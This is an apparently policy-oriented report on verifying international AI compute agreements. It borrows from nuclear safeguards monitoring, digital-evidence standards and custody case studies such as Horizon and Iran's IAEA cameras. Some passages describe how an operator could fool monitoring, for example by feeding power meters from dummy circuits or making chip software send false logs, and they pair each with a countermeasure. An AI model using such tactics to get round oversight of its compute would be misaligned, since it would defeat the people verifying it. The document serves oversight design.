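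A better remedy is a scheme in which each message has exactly one valid signature, so the instrument can't vary the signature. RSA, another widely used algorithm, has this property if the rules fix how the signer pads the message, though a large quantum computer could break RSA. The problem also affects the network taps proposed for AI data centres. The operator can recompute a tap's hashes to check that they contain no secrets, but it can't recompute the tap's signatures without the private key.

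### Signed data from the test ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, has a worldwide network of monitoring stations. Some record vibrations in the ground, sea or air, and others sample the air for radioactive material. Many states rely on the same data, so a shared secret key would be unsuitable. The Sandia paper *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommends public-key authentication at all critical stations.

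Stations also receive commands, and a forged command might switch off a sensor or change its settings. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* therefore calls for public-key authentication of commands as well as data. It also recommends tamper protection for the sensors, few network services at each station, and a short-term archive from which a station could resend data after a failed transmission.

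*Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* describes a test of digital signatures on an automatic air sampler, which sends its results as messages in a standard format.

1. The sampler produces a message with its measurements.
2. A FORTEZZA card, a security card developed for the US government, signs the message.
3. The station sends the signed message.
4. The recipient verifies the signature.

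The network's planners had considered S/MIME for messages from all stations of this type. S/MIME is an open e-mail standard that attaches the signature and the public-key certificate to the message, so ordinary e-mail software can check the signature.

Each station also needs someone to manage its keys. Craft proposed a public-key system for this in *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System*. In 2022 the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, was training station staff online to generate key pairs and submit certificate requests. The people who hold the keys may therefore work for the state that the station monitors. If that state ordered them to sign false data, the signatures would still be valid.

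The network can tolerate this weakness because shock waves from a large explosion also reach stations in other countries, whose recordings would conflict with a false one. A training run inside a data centre sends no comparable signal to instruments abroad.

FORTEZZA cards used DSA with SHA-1, which no longer resists collisions. It is unclear which algorithms the stations adopted afterwards, or whether anyone has since protected the oldest archives with newer algorithms. The network passes its data to member states, so if the old signatures became forgeable, anyone who doubted a recording could compare the copies that different states had kept.

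### Cameras and seals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its cameras watch places such as spent-fuel ponds when no inspector is present. *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance* (Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues) explains that the camera signs each image close to the image sensor, before the image leaves a tamper-indicating enclosure. The enclosure reveals whether someone has opened or pierced it, but doesn't keep intruders out. When inspectors later review the images, they can verify the signatures and check the enclosure for damage.

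The IAEA says its current generation of cameras has three layers of cryptographic protection. The image sensor, critical electronics and secret keys sit together in a core component with its own active tamper detection. The agency also encrypts the images to keep outsiders from seeing inside the facility. But a host without the decryption key can't read the data leaving its territory, whereas the host in Simmons's scheme could. It must instead rely on knowing what the camera can see and how it works.

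The IAEA's older figures were more than 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 installed seals. It reported 1,414 cameras and 25,600 verified seals for 2022, and 1,376 cameras and 26,000 verified seals for 2023. The number of cameras has therefore changed little. The older seal figure is not directly comparable with the later two, because inspectors may not verify every installed seal in a given year.

Seals show whether anyone has opened a container or a piece of equipment. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), inspectors can check a new type of passive seal on the spot, so fewer seals have to go back to headquarters. The agency has also begun to replace its electronic seals with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, which it had installed at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025. Asymmetric cryptography is another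 name for public-key cryptography. In a data centre, seals could protect server racks, cable junctions and the cases of monitoring devices.

Inspectors can review recordings at the facility or receive them remotely. The IAEA monitored 159 facilities remotely in 2022. Remote transmission gives the host less opportunity to withhold recordings. Withholding was at issue in the agency's dispute with Iran over camera records.

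### Deceiving the sensor

Someone can deceive even a perfectly secure camera by putting a photograph of a quiet storage hall in front of the lens, because the camera will still sign its pictures. Installing several cameras in view of one another makes this harder. Baldwin and Sickafoose's group also proposed shining spots of light into the scene in an unpredictable pattern and checking that the same pattern appears in the images.

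The researchers tested the idea on an IAEA camera that viewed a toolbox through about two metres of mirrors and lenses. They had lamps of four wavelengths, and a blue spot on the toolbox was visible to the naked eye even in a bright room. If each lamp is either on or off, there are 16 possible patterns for one image and about a trillion for ten consecutive images, so a prepared film would almost certainly show the wrong patterns. But the researchers had not yet written the software to recognise the spots, and they did not test whether a forger could detect the light and add matching spots to a false image in real time.

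In places with high radiation, the IAEA uses analogue cameras, which cannot sign their images because their signal is not digital. *Use of Specialized Security Techniques to Enhance the Authenticity of Surveillance Data* (Simlinger, Rocchi and Hadfi, 2014) describes two substitutes for signing that the agency was testing. One is a chip that monitors the wiring and detects changes in real time. The other is forensic software that identifies a camera by the slight pattern of noise its sensor leaves in every picture. Preliminary tests of the noise pattern were promising, but the agency had run them on its newer digital cameras.

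The operator of an AI data centre could deceive inspectors in similar ways, by feeding a power meter from a dummy circuit or having the software on a chip send false information to an uncompromised logging program. The inspectorate could respond as the camera designers did, by running a known computing job at a random time and checking that the power meters, network taps and chip logs all register it. Baldwin similarly suggests that spent-fuel instruments should never be switched off, and that between measurements the system should occasionally expose them to a reference source of radiation to confirm that they still respond. Running a known job would show that the data centre's sensors were connected to some real hardware, but not that they monitored every chip on the site.

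### A trusted copy from the operator's instruments

Nuclear operators already weigh, count and measure their material, so an inspectorate can sometimes use their measurements instead of installing its own sensors. *International Nuclear Safeguards and Sandia National Laboratories (SNL)* (Haddal, Blair and Finch) describes how Sandia's Enhanced Data Authentication System branches the signal close to the operator's sensor. One branch continues to the operator's own system, and the other gives the inspectorate a trusted copy. The system is also meant to assure the operator that it passes on no sensitive information.

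The position of the branch matters because the operator can alter data between the sensor and the branch without making the two copies differ. After the branch, a change to the operator's copy will make it differ from the inspectorate's. Cankaya's optical splitters use the same principle, but they copy hashes instead of readable measurements.

Sandia began the project in 2008 and built prototypes from standard and custom parts. By 2016 it had completed a field trial at a working nuclear facility under international safeguards. Haddal and colleagues conclude that the system let an inspectorate monitor the operator's instruments securely without unduly burdening the operator. They give no figures for lost data or for differences between the copies, and they don't say whether anyone tried to defeat the system. Sandia was also reporting on its own design. The trial is therefore good evidence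 that a working plant can accommodate such a branch, but weak evidence about how it would hold up against a dishonest operator.

### Several recipients for one data stream

Baldwin named four parties that might want data from one spent-fuel instrument at a plant that prepares fuel for burial: the IAEA, a regional inspectorate such as Euratom, the national regulator and the operator. Public-key signatures would let all of them check the same data, but they might still disagree about when each should see the results and what should happen next.

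The operator might want the measurement to decide how much heat a burial canister can take, while the IAEA wants it to check the operator's declaration. The operator must therefore hand over its declaration before it sees the result, because otherwise it could copy the measured value. Under a compute agreement, the operator would likewise need to commit to its account of what the chips did before it learns what the inspectorate's power meters recorded.

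The parties also have to agree on who controls the instrument and whether one of them can stop the fuel from going to burial. Baldwin thinks sharing is simplest if only one party can change the settings. If several can, the instrument has to authenticate their commands as well as its data. The IAEA requires a vulnerability assessment before an instrument enters routine use, and a further one if the agency will share it.

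For AI hardware, control would include the right to update firmware. If the operator can update the signing device without the inspectorate's approval, it may be able to change what the device signs. If the inspectorate can update it without the operator's approval, the operator has to worry that an update will add a hidden channel. Both sides should have to sign an update before the device accepts it, even though either could then delay an urgent repair.

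### Volume, secrecy and replacement in AI data centres

The running example's 100,000 chips are about 73 times the number of cameras that the IAEA maintained worldwide in 2023. A computer can easily check the signatures of so many chips, but understanding the records is harder. Wagman and Nicula-Golovei, in *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology*, explain that the IAEA's cameras already produce large amounts of data for inspectors to review. By mid-2025, the agency had authorised deep learning software for reviewing images from seven facilities in Canada. An inspectorate can improve such software by comparing its results with what people see in the images, but it can't do the same with workload hashes, because a person can't learn anything about a workload by looking at its hash.

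The agency also reports that its surveillance systems, seals and other field equipment exceed 99.9% availability, which it calculates from the number of failures per use. If 99.9% of the records in the running example arrived, 144,000 would still be missing each day, even with no cheating.

Commercial secrecy makes Simmons's solution harder to apply, because in his scheme no party has to keep any of the data secret from another. An operator could share hashes on those terms, but not model weights or customers' requests. Simmons's linked channels could convince a tribunal that a hash was genuine, but the tribunal would still need the data, or a result from an evaluation environment like Cankaya's, to learn whether the hash came from a forbidden training run.

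Nuclear inspectors can often repeat a measurement because the material is still there. If a camera beside a fuel pond fails, they may be able to count and measure the fuel again, though this may be expensive. A computation leaves nothing comparable behind once the operator has erased the chips and deleted the weights. Inspectors can rerun it only if the operator has kept the data, so a gap in the records may be impossible to repair.

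Hardware also changes much faster in data centres than in nuclear monitoring. Sandia's 2014 experiment used the DCM-C5 camera, and by mid-2025 the IAEA had only "almost completed" its move to cameras based on that design and a related one. Nvidia now introduces a new generation of AI chips roughly every year. It would be hard to finish assessing each generation's signing hardware before the next one arrived. Devices on power lines or network cables could stay in service longer, though faster links would eventually require new devices too.

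Slow replacement is risky too, because cameras installed in the past few years may still be signing images well into the 2030s. There is no clear public evidence that the IAEA has begun fitting its cameras and seals with post-quantum signatures. A compute inspectorate could make this upgrade easier by putting the signing electronics in a separate module that it can swap without replacing the sensor. But technicians would have to open the tamper-indicating enclosure for every swap, and someone would have to record who opened it, when, and what they installed.

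## Evidence handling standards and the transfer of records to an inspectorate

Nuclear inspectorates negotiate their procedures with the states they inspect. An inspectorate for AI compute could also borrow from police and corporate forensics, where an international standard already covers the handling of digital evidence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly produced *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), usually called ISO/IEC 27037. It covers the process from discovery to safe storage, but not later analysis of the evidence.

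### ISO/IEC 27037 and its companions

The standard divides the work into four processes:

- Identification is searching for potential evidence, recognising it and documenting it.
- Collection is gathering the physical items that contain it, for example by taking away a laptop.
- Acquisition is copying a defined set of data, such as everything on the laptop's disk.
- Preservation is protecting the integrity and original condition of what the investigators have gathered or copied.

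It also sets four requirements for the people who do this work. Auditability means an outsider can tell from their notes what they did. Justifiability means they can defend their choice of method. Repeatability means the same procedure on the same equipment gives the same result, and reproducibility means the result is also the same on different equipment. Hashing a stored file easily meets the last two requirements, because any computer will compute the same digits from the same file in 2036 as in 2026.

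A Digital Evidence First Responder has the authority, training and qualifications to act first at the scene. A Digital Evidence Specialist can do the same job and also has the skills for more technical tasks, such as copying a computer's working memory or capturing network traffic. An annex covers the minimum documentation that should accompany evidence when it changes hands. The annex is "informative", which in standards language means that it gives guidance but imposes no requirements.

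The first edition of ISO/IEC 27037 is still current after fourteen years. IsecT's guide *ISO/IEC 27037* (2026), updated in August, notes that ISO and IEC confirmed the standard unchanged in 2018. Another ISO/IEC review closed in December 2023 and kept it in force. BSI, the British standards body, lists its identical edition as current but under review, and the American National Standards Institute published an identical US edition in 2024.

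Three companion standards from 2015 cover related work. ISO/IEC 27041 explains how to show that an investigative method is fit for purpose. ISO/IEC 27042 covers analysing and interpreting the evidence. ISO/IEC 27043, *Incident investigation principles and processes*, outlines a whole investigation, from advance preparation to closure. In October 2026, ISO approved a project that may lead to a further standard, *Requirements for the identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of DLT-based digital evidence*. DLT (distributed ledger technology) includes the public blockchains where an operator might anchor its roots.

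### Applying the standard to a running cluster

ISO/IEC 27037 lists hard drives, phones, memory cards, cameras and networked computers among the devices it covers. The list is open-ended, but IsecT describes the standard's scope as traditional IT rather than cloud computing. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Mapping the Forensic Standard ISO/IEC 27037 to Cloud Computing* (2013) was an early attempt to close that gap. Dykstra (2014) presented the mapping at a forensic science conference and also discussed how cloud customers were writing forensic requirements into their service contracts. A compute agreement would similarly have to include forensic requirements, because an inspectorate can't use a search warrant to enter a foreign data centre and would need rights agreed in advance.

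The first technical difficulty is imaging. To preserve a disk, investigators normally copy every bit of it, including deleted files, but the memory of an active cluster changes while it is being copied. If each of the 100,000 chips in the running example has 80 gigabytes of memory, like an Nvidia H100, the site has 8 petabytes of working memory. Copying one chip's memory over a link that carries 50 gigabytes a second takes 1.6 seconds, during which the chip could overwrite all of it dozens of times. The copy would mix numbers from different moments, and a second copy would differ from the first, so the procedure would be neither repeatable nor reproducible. Pausing the chip, as in Shavit's design, gives a clean copy, but the other chips in the same run then have to wait. Unplugging the chip to take it away would erase its memory.

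Investigators sometimes have to access a live system. For such cases, the website Trackr.Live lists the principle that whoever accesses original data must be competent to do so and able to give evidence explaining the consequences. For a cluster, this would mean recording who paused which chips, for how long, and how the pause affected the run.

The standard defines acquisition as copying "data within a defined set", which need not be a whole device. A compute agreement can define the set as the activity records, attestation reports, certificates and weight snapshots. These are ordinary files that don't change once the chip or firmware has written them, and investigators can copy and hash them like any others.

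Preparation is a bigger problem. ISO/IEC describe the four processes as essentially reactive and leave out "forensic readiness", an organisation's ability to collect and protect evidence before it knows of any incident. The 2036 dispute depends almost entirely on readiness, because no investigator can recover a record that nobody wrote in 2026. ISO/IEC 27043 includes preparation but gives only a general overview.

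Under the standard, the investigation should also be impartial, but the people who know how to find a record among 52.6 billion work for the accused operator. A practical compromise is for the operator's engineer to type the commands while the inspectorate's specialist watches and keeps a separate log. If the inspectorate removes a chip to look for tampering, it also needs rules for physical evidence. BSI's *Forensic sciences recognition recording collecting transport and storage of items* covers these but leaves the recovery of data from storage media to ISO/IEC 27037.

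The standard lists MD5 and SHA-1 as common hash functions for checking that two sets of data are identical. This is outdated because neither function resists collisions any longer, so a compute agreement should itself specify stronger ones.

### A handover in 2036

In October 2036 the inspectorate asks for the records of June 2026. The handover could go as follows.

1. *Notice.* The inspectorate names the month in writing, and the operator must stop deleting anything that dates from it. The inspectorate does not yet say which chips it suspects.
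2. *Selection.* It asks for every activity record from that month. There are 4.32 billion of them, and at one kilobyte each they fit on a single large disk. Asking only for the 5,000 suspected chips would reduce the volume to 216 gigabytes but would show the operator how much the inspectorate knew.
3. *Hash check.* Specialists from both sides copy the records and recompute the hashes up to a root that the inspectorate received in 2026. June's records lie next to each other in the log, so about 70 further hashes are enough to connect the whole month to the root.
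4. *Signature check.* They check each chip's signatures against its certificate and against the lists of certificates revoked by June 2026.
5. *Sealing.* They write two identical disks, put each in a tamper-indicating bag with a numbered seal, and photograph the seals.
6. *Custody form.* Both sides sign a form that describes the disks, the checks and any discrepancy.
7. *Transport or on-site review.* The activity records leave with two couriers, one from each side. Weight snapshots stay in the data centre, where the parties examine them in a closed environment, as in the challenge procedure of Cankaya's network-tap design.
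8. *Storage.* One disk goes to the inspectorate and the other to a neutral party. Both keep a list of everyone who opens the bag.
9. *Return or destruction.* When the case is over, both sides watch the disks being wiped or take them back, and sign for it. The inspectorate keeps the form and the hashes.

The checks are quick for a month's records. A processor core that hashes a gigabyte a second would get through the 4.3 terabytes in 72 minutes. If a core can check 10,000 signatures a second, the signatures would take one core five days, or 100 cores a little over an hour.

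Both checks are worth doing before anyone signs the form, because the signed form settles who is responsible for later damage. The operator has to explain a record that fails at the handover, while the inspectorate has to explain one that passes and then fails at a hearing a year later. The specialists should still seal and accept a record that fails at the handover, and note the failure on the form. Otherwise the operator could take the record away and return with a better explanation and perhaps an altered file.

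During the few days between notice and copying, the operator could destroy records, but it couldn't alter them without contradicting the roots.

Wiping the disks at the end doesn't rule out a hidden copy. An operator worried about its secrets has to rely on limits to what the inspectorate can copy, which is why the snapshots stay in the building.

### The custody form

The parties could use CEN's *Digital Chain of Custody for CBRNE Evidence* (2024) as a starting point for the fields of the form. It is a technical specification from the European standards committee for evidence about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials. It recommends recording who holds the evidence, when and where each transfer happened, how the holder packed it, and the status of each transfer point. CEN's companion part on concepts adds that organisations should protect the data's integrity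 at each of these points.

Here is an example entry for the record that chip 48,213 made at 14:07 on 3 June 2026. The names and numbers are invented, and a real form would give the full hash.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Case 2036-17, disk A, record 1 of 4,320,000,000 in the attached index |
| Description | Activity record, chip 48,213, dated 3 June 2026, 14:07 UTC, containing weights hash 9c41 |
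| Hash of the record | SHA-256, beginning 5be0 |
| Earlier commitment | Matches the root of 3 June 2026, 15:00 UTC, timestamped at 15:00:20 |
| Signature | Valid; certificate not revoked on 3 June 2026 |
| Earlier holders | Operator's archive 2026–2031; storage contractor 2031–2033, no transfer form; operator's archive since 2033 |
| Released by | J. Berg, archive manager, for the operator |
| Received by | P. Silva, digital evidence specialist, for the inspectorate |
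| Time and place | 14 October 2036, 10:42 UTC, operator's data centre, room 3 |
| Reason | Alleged undeclared training run, June 2026 |
| Packaging | Bag sealed with seal 0041877; seal intact |
| Changes or defects | None to the record; two years without custody papers |
| Next holder | Inspectorate's evidence store, due 16 October 2036 |
| Signatures | Both parties |

The two undocumented years with the contractor matter little for this record, because it still matches a root from 2026. They matter more for a missing record, because the operator can say that the contractor lost it, and without a transfer form nobody can show whether the contractor ever had it.

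ISO/IEC have two terms for such losses. Spoliation means making or allowing a change to potential evidence that reduces its value, and tampering means doing so deliberately. An operator that let its disks decay might therefore be responsible for spoliation but not tampering. An agreement could set a mild penalty for spoliation and a severe one for tampering, although the inspectorate would still have to find out which had occurred.

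Filling in a form for each record would take 4.32 billion forms, so one form covers each disk and an index lists the records on it. The specialists extract an entry like the one above only when a record becomes important in the dispute. Each side keeps a signed paper copy and sends a hash of the form to the log and to the timestamp authorities. The ink signatures are useful in a dispute this long because they don't depend on an algorithm that might fail.

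Few published studies measure how often people follow custody procedures correctly, so the error rate is hard to estimate. NIST's *Evidence Management Steering Committee Report* (2025) identifies ways to strengthen evidence management, but the US standards agency presents it as the view of an outside committee, and the committee's advice can't replace a measured error rate. Even staff who carry out each of the nine steps correctly 99% of the time will make at least one error in about 9% of handovers, if errors are independent.

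An inspectorate could measure how often its staff miss mistakes by running trial handovers with a deliberate mistake in each, such as a wrong seal number or an altered record. If staff caught every mistake in 300 trials, the inspectorate could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1% of mistakes of that kind. After 30 perfect trials, the true rate might still be almost 10%. The agreement should also specify which errors make a record inadmissible and which the parties can correct with a signed note, so that a guilty operator can't get a genuine record excluded over a misspelt name.

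### Who stores the records

The handover works only if the operator still has the records in 2036. In 2026, the parties can choose one of three arrangements or combine them.

| Arrangement | Secrecy | Risk of loss | Ability to convince other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator keeps the data, inspectorate keeps the hashes | Best, because the data never leave the operator | High, because the operator can delete everything | Strong if the data appear and match, weak if they don't appear |
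| Store under joint seal | Good, because neither side can open it unnoticed | Moderate, because one fire or seizure can destroy it | Strong, because both sides saw what went in |
| Copies in a neutral depository | Depends on encryption and on the host state | Lowest | Strongest, if other states trust the depository |

Leaving the data with the operator is the cheapest arrangement, and most of the technical proposals assume it. However, the inspectorate then holds only hashes, and a file can't be restored from its hash. If the operator destroys the archive and accepts the penalty, the inspectorate can't show anyone else what the records contained. It could treat the refusal to produce them as a sign of guilt, as Shavit suggests, but allies of the accused state might prefer to accept that a storage system failed.

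Keeping the records in a store under joint seal prevents anyone from deleting them unnoticed. The store could be a locked room at the data centre with a seal from each side on the door, like the seals on nuclear containers. The seals would show that someone had entered, but they would not stop the operator's government from sending soldiers in. Disks wear out, so the parties would need to open the room together every few years to replace them.

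A depository in a third country protects best against loss. If each storage site has a 5% chance of losing its copy within ten years, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing every copy is 0.25% with two sites and about 0.01% with three. Accidents at distant sites may well be nearly independent, but a common software fault or a war could affect several sites at once. To keep the contents secret from the host state, the operator can encrypt the files and split the key into three shares, held by the operator, the inspectorate and the depository. Any two shares would open the files. The inspectorate and the depository could therefore open them without the operator's consent, which would help if the operator obstructed an inspection but would also leave the operator exposed if the other two colluded.

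Size limits what the parties can deposit. Ten years of activity records come to about 530 terabytes, or 27 disks of 20 terabytes each, so the parties can easily keep three copies. The weight snapshots in Shavit's scheme would fill about 1,800 such disks a year, and they are also the operator's most valuable secrets.

The parties could deposit a random sample of the snapshots instead. Each day the operator would send the inspectorate the hashes of that day's snapshots. The inspectorate would pick one snapshot in every 1,000 only after receiving the hashes. Once both sides had checked the selected snapshot's hash on a machine they both trust, the operator would put a copy under joint seal. The sample would total 3,650 snapshots, or 36.5 terabytes, a year. The disputed run would have produced about 15,000 snapshots, and about 15 of them would be in the sealed store. The chance that the store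 contained none is about one in three million. If the operator destroyed its own archive in 2031, the inspectorate would still have pieces of the forbidden model, and the operator would have to explain where they came from. If the operator refused to hand over a selected snapshot, the inspectorate would know within a day instead of ten years later.

This sample seems well worth its cost. The most sensible arrangement would be to keep activity records in all three places, a sample of snapshots under joint seal, and everything else with the operator.

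### How long to keep them

Existing law does not require companies to keep logs for anything like ten years. Article 18 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service, but Article 19 requires them to keep the system's automatically generated logs for only six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. These duties did not yet apply in June 2026, and they cover high-risk systems in use rather than training runs, so they would not settle the dispute in the running example. They do show which records a legislature considered worth keeping. If the same periods applied in the example, the operator could delete the record of 3 June 2026 that December, while a description of the finished system might survive into 2037. An inspectorate would then have the operator's description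 of the system but no logs to check it against.

A compute agreement should base its retention period on the longest dispute it allows. If a party may make an accusation up to ten years after the event, and the proceedings may take three more, the operator has to keep the records for at least thirteen years, and fifteen would leave some margin. A formal notice should also suspend deletion of the records it names until the case ends, because otherwise the accused could delay the case until the retention period ran out.

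The same period need not apply to everything, as the storage requirements for the running example show.

| Kind of data | One year | Fifteen years |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly root hashes | 280 kilobytes | 4.2 megabytes |
| Activity records | 53 terabytes | 790 terabytes |
| All weight snapshots | 36.5 petabytes | 548 petabytes |
| Snapshots, one in 1,000 | 36.5 terabytes | 548 terabytes |

The parties can keep the roots forever and the activity records for the full fifteen years. An operator may agree to keep the complete set of snapshots for only a few years, with the sealed sample covering the rest of the period. A fixed date for deleting the snapshots outside the sample would at least settle whether their absence is suspicious, provided that the operator logs each deletion and the inspectorate confirms that the date has passed.

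Storing network traffic raises a legal problem that storing chip records mostly doesn't, because the traffic contains users' requests, many of which include personal data. European data protection law doesn't allow companies to keep such data for longer than they need it. An operator that stored the plaintext for fifteen years would need a legal basis, which the states making the agreement would probably have to create.

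### Certified hashes in US federal courts

In US federal court, a party that presents evidence ordinarily has to show that the evidence is what the party claims it is, often by calling a witness. Since December 2017, Rules 902(13) and 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence have allowed a written certificate from a qualified person to replace that witness for many digital records.

Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system that produces an accurate result. An engineer might certify, for instance, that a chip's firmware correctly logged the chip's activity. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file, if a process of digital identification authenticates the copy. Usually, a specialist certifies that the copy and the original have the same hash, and the court can accept that they are identical without her testimony.

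A party relying on a certificate to authenticate a record must give its opponent reasonable written notice before the trial and make the record and certificate available for inspection. The opponent can then challenge the certificate. Even if the court accepts the certificate, it establishes only that the record is authentic, and the opponent may still argue that the contents are false, irrelevant or inadmissible hearsay.

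A certificate under Rule 902(14) would be much easier for an inspectorate to obtain, because any competent specialist can compute a hash in 2036. Few people will be able to vouch for firmware from 2026 by then, and those who can may have worked for the operator or the chipmaker. Comparing hashes normally requires an original, however. If the operator had destroyed its copy, a judge would have to decide whether a hash received in 2026 could take the original's place.

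These rules bind only US federal courts, so an agreement between countries would need its own version. The agreement could treat a certificate signed by one specialist from each side as proof that a copy matches the hash received in 2026, unless a party objects with reasons within sixty days. The hearing could then focus on whether the record was accurate when the chip made it.

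## Cases in which the custody of records was disputed

An authentic record may still have been wrong when the machine made it. Courts in England and Wales have mostly dealt with this possibility by presuming that computers work properly. The Post Office prosecutions show the harm this presumption can do when the computer is faulty and the accuser controls access to the records.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

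In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. If a branch held less cash than Horizon's records showed it should, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. By 2015, British courts had convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that involved Horizon's figures. The Post Office had brought most of these cases itself.

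The branch terminals made the records and Fujitsu stored them. The Post Office, which was both the alleged victim and the prosecutor, decided which records to ask Fujitsu for. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed section 69 on the advice of the Law Commission, the body that reviews English law. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence of a fault. Subpostmasters needed that evidence to rebut the presumption, but Fujitsu held the error logs.

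In December 2019, the High Court ruled on the reliability of the Post Office's Horizon accounting system in *Bates v Post Office*, a civil case brought by about 550 subpostmasters. The judge found that software bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete a branch's data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. Nobody could establish how often this had happened, because for much of the period Fujitsu's logs recorded at most when privileged users logged on and off, not what they did.

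The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon, its branch accounting system. In May 2024, Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to reform the legal presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise, and it took submissions until that April. As of mid-2025, the presumption was still in force and the ministry had not said what would replace it.

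An append-only log would have preserved the false balances as Horizon computed them, so it would not have protected the subpostmasters from the bugs. It could have exposed some of the remote changes if someone outside Fujitsu had held the log's root hashes.

A compute agreement must specify whether chip logs are presumed accurate. In the 2036 dispute, the accused party holds the logs, so a presumption of accuracy could protect a guilty operator whose records are all labeled "climate model". It could also harm an innocent operator whose firmware miscounted. A sensible rule would let a party rely on the presumption only if it had disclosed its fault reports and remote-access logs, including what each privileged user changed.

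### Camera recordings that inspectors could not watch

The Post Office held the records in its dispute with the subpostmasters and chose which ones to show. The IAEA faced a similar problem in Iran, although it owned the cameras that made the recordings. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the parts of its 2015 nuclear agreement that went beyond its ordinary safeguards obligations. Under a temporary arrangement, the cameras would keep running for up to three months, but the recordings would stay in Iran and the inspectors would not see them.

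The IAEA hoped to recover the recordings later and use them to restore its "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken account of what it monitors. Iran and the IAEA extended the arrangement to 24 June. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), Iran never replied when the agency asked what would happen after that date. The agency had only informal indications that the cameras were still recording.

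On 23 June, an apparent sabotage attack, which Iran blames on Israel, hit a workshop at Karaj that made parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. Iran removed the four cameras there, and inspectors did not see them until 4 September, 73 days after the attack. One camera was destroyed, one was badly damaged and two looked intact. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing from the remains Iran showed the inspectors. They recovered the storage media from the other three cameras and sealed them without examining them. The agency wrote that it was "not in a position to recover continuity of knowledge" over the activities these cameras had recorded.

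Iran's atomic energy organisation insisted that "the records were destroyed by sabotage", according to Arms Control Today's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, doubted that the storage unit had simply vanished and called its disappearance "very strange". In an October letter, Iran said it was investigating whether the attackers had used the agency's cameras. Arms Control Today's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* reports that Grossi rejected the idea and offered to let Iran inspect the cameras in the presence of IAEA officials.

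The explosion could have destroyed the missing storage unit, or someone could have removed it from the wreckage. In the terms of ISO/IEC 27037, the loss might be spoliation or tampering. The inspectors had no way to tell which, because Iran alone held the remains for 73 days. The cameras could sign images, but this did not help because nobody could produce the recording.

The gap at Karaj then grew. On 12 September, Iran agreed to let inspectors service the cameras and replace their storage media, which would remain in Iran under both sides' seals. A second IAEA report of September 2021 records that inspectors did this later that month everywhere except Karaj, where Iran turned them away on 26 September. The agency could not install new cameras there until December, and it was not certain whether the workshop had produced anything in the meantime.

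The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) reports that, because of the lost data, the agency could no longer "recover full continuity of knowledge" about Iran's output of two centrifuge components after 23 February 2021. The agency could still check Iran's later declarations against the remaining recordings. But in June 2022, when 27 of these cameras were in place, Iran announced that they would be removed. Inspectors took down the first ones, at a research centre in Tehran and two workshops in Esfahan, and left the cameras and their data there under IAEA seals. The agency thought it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the interruption lasted no more than three to four weeks, but it lasted much longer.

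The seals could not protect the only copy from destruction. In June 2025, Israel bombed the Tehran research centre and may have destroyed the recordings, if they were still there.

Separately, IAEA inspectors have had no access to Iran's main nuclear sites since the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* quotes a report of 13 November 2026 in which Grossi wrote that it was "more than a year since the agency lost continuity of knowledge" over Iran's declared stocks of highly enriched uranium. The agency can't verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of this uranium, so it cannot conclude that Iran has not diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. This is different from finding that Iran has done so.

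The IAEA's governing board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026 for failing to comply with its nuclear obligations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Dawn reports that Kazem Gharibabadi, an Iranian deputy foreign minister, responded that the agency lost continuity of knowledge only after the United States and Israel had attacked sites under safeguards, and that it couldn't expect Iran to bear the costs.

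An AI operator could make the same argument about a data centre that its accuser had bombed or hacked. A compute agreement should therefore specify the consequences if records disappear in an attack. Any copies meant for a neutral depository would also have to leave the operator's territory while the parties were still cooperating.

### Samples and recordings from Khan Shaykhun

The inspectors in Iran knew where the recordings had come from but could not see them. In Syria, investigators of a chemical attack had plenty of evidence, but other people had collected much of it. The nerve agent sarin killed dozens of people in the opposition-held town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons, sent a fact-finding mission to the region, but the town was too dangerous for its inspectors to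 enter.

The inspectors attended autopsies in a neighbouring country and watched medical staff take blood and urine from casualties there. For soil and other samples from the town, they relied on local people and organisations, including the White Helmets, a rescue service in opposition-held areas. Witnesses and rescuers had made most of the videos and photographs. The mission could document the custody of these samples and recordings only from the moment it received them. In June 2017, it concluded that the victims had been exposed to sarin or a similar substance.

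In October 2017, a joint OPCW and UN investigation reported that it was confident the Syrian government had released the sarin. Russia, Syria's ally, objected that no independent person had guarded the samples between the crater and the handover, so opponents of the government could have contaminated them or staged the scene. It also criticised the investigators for not visiting the town.

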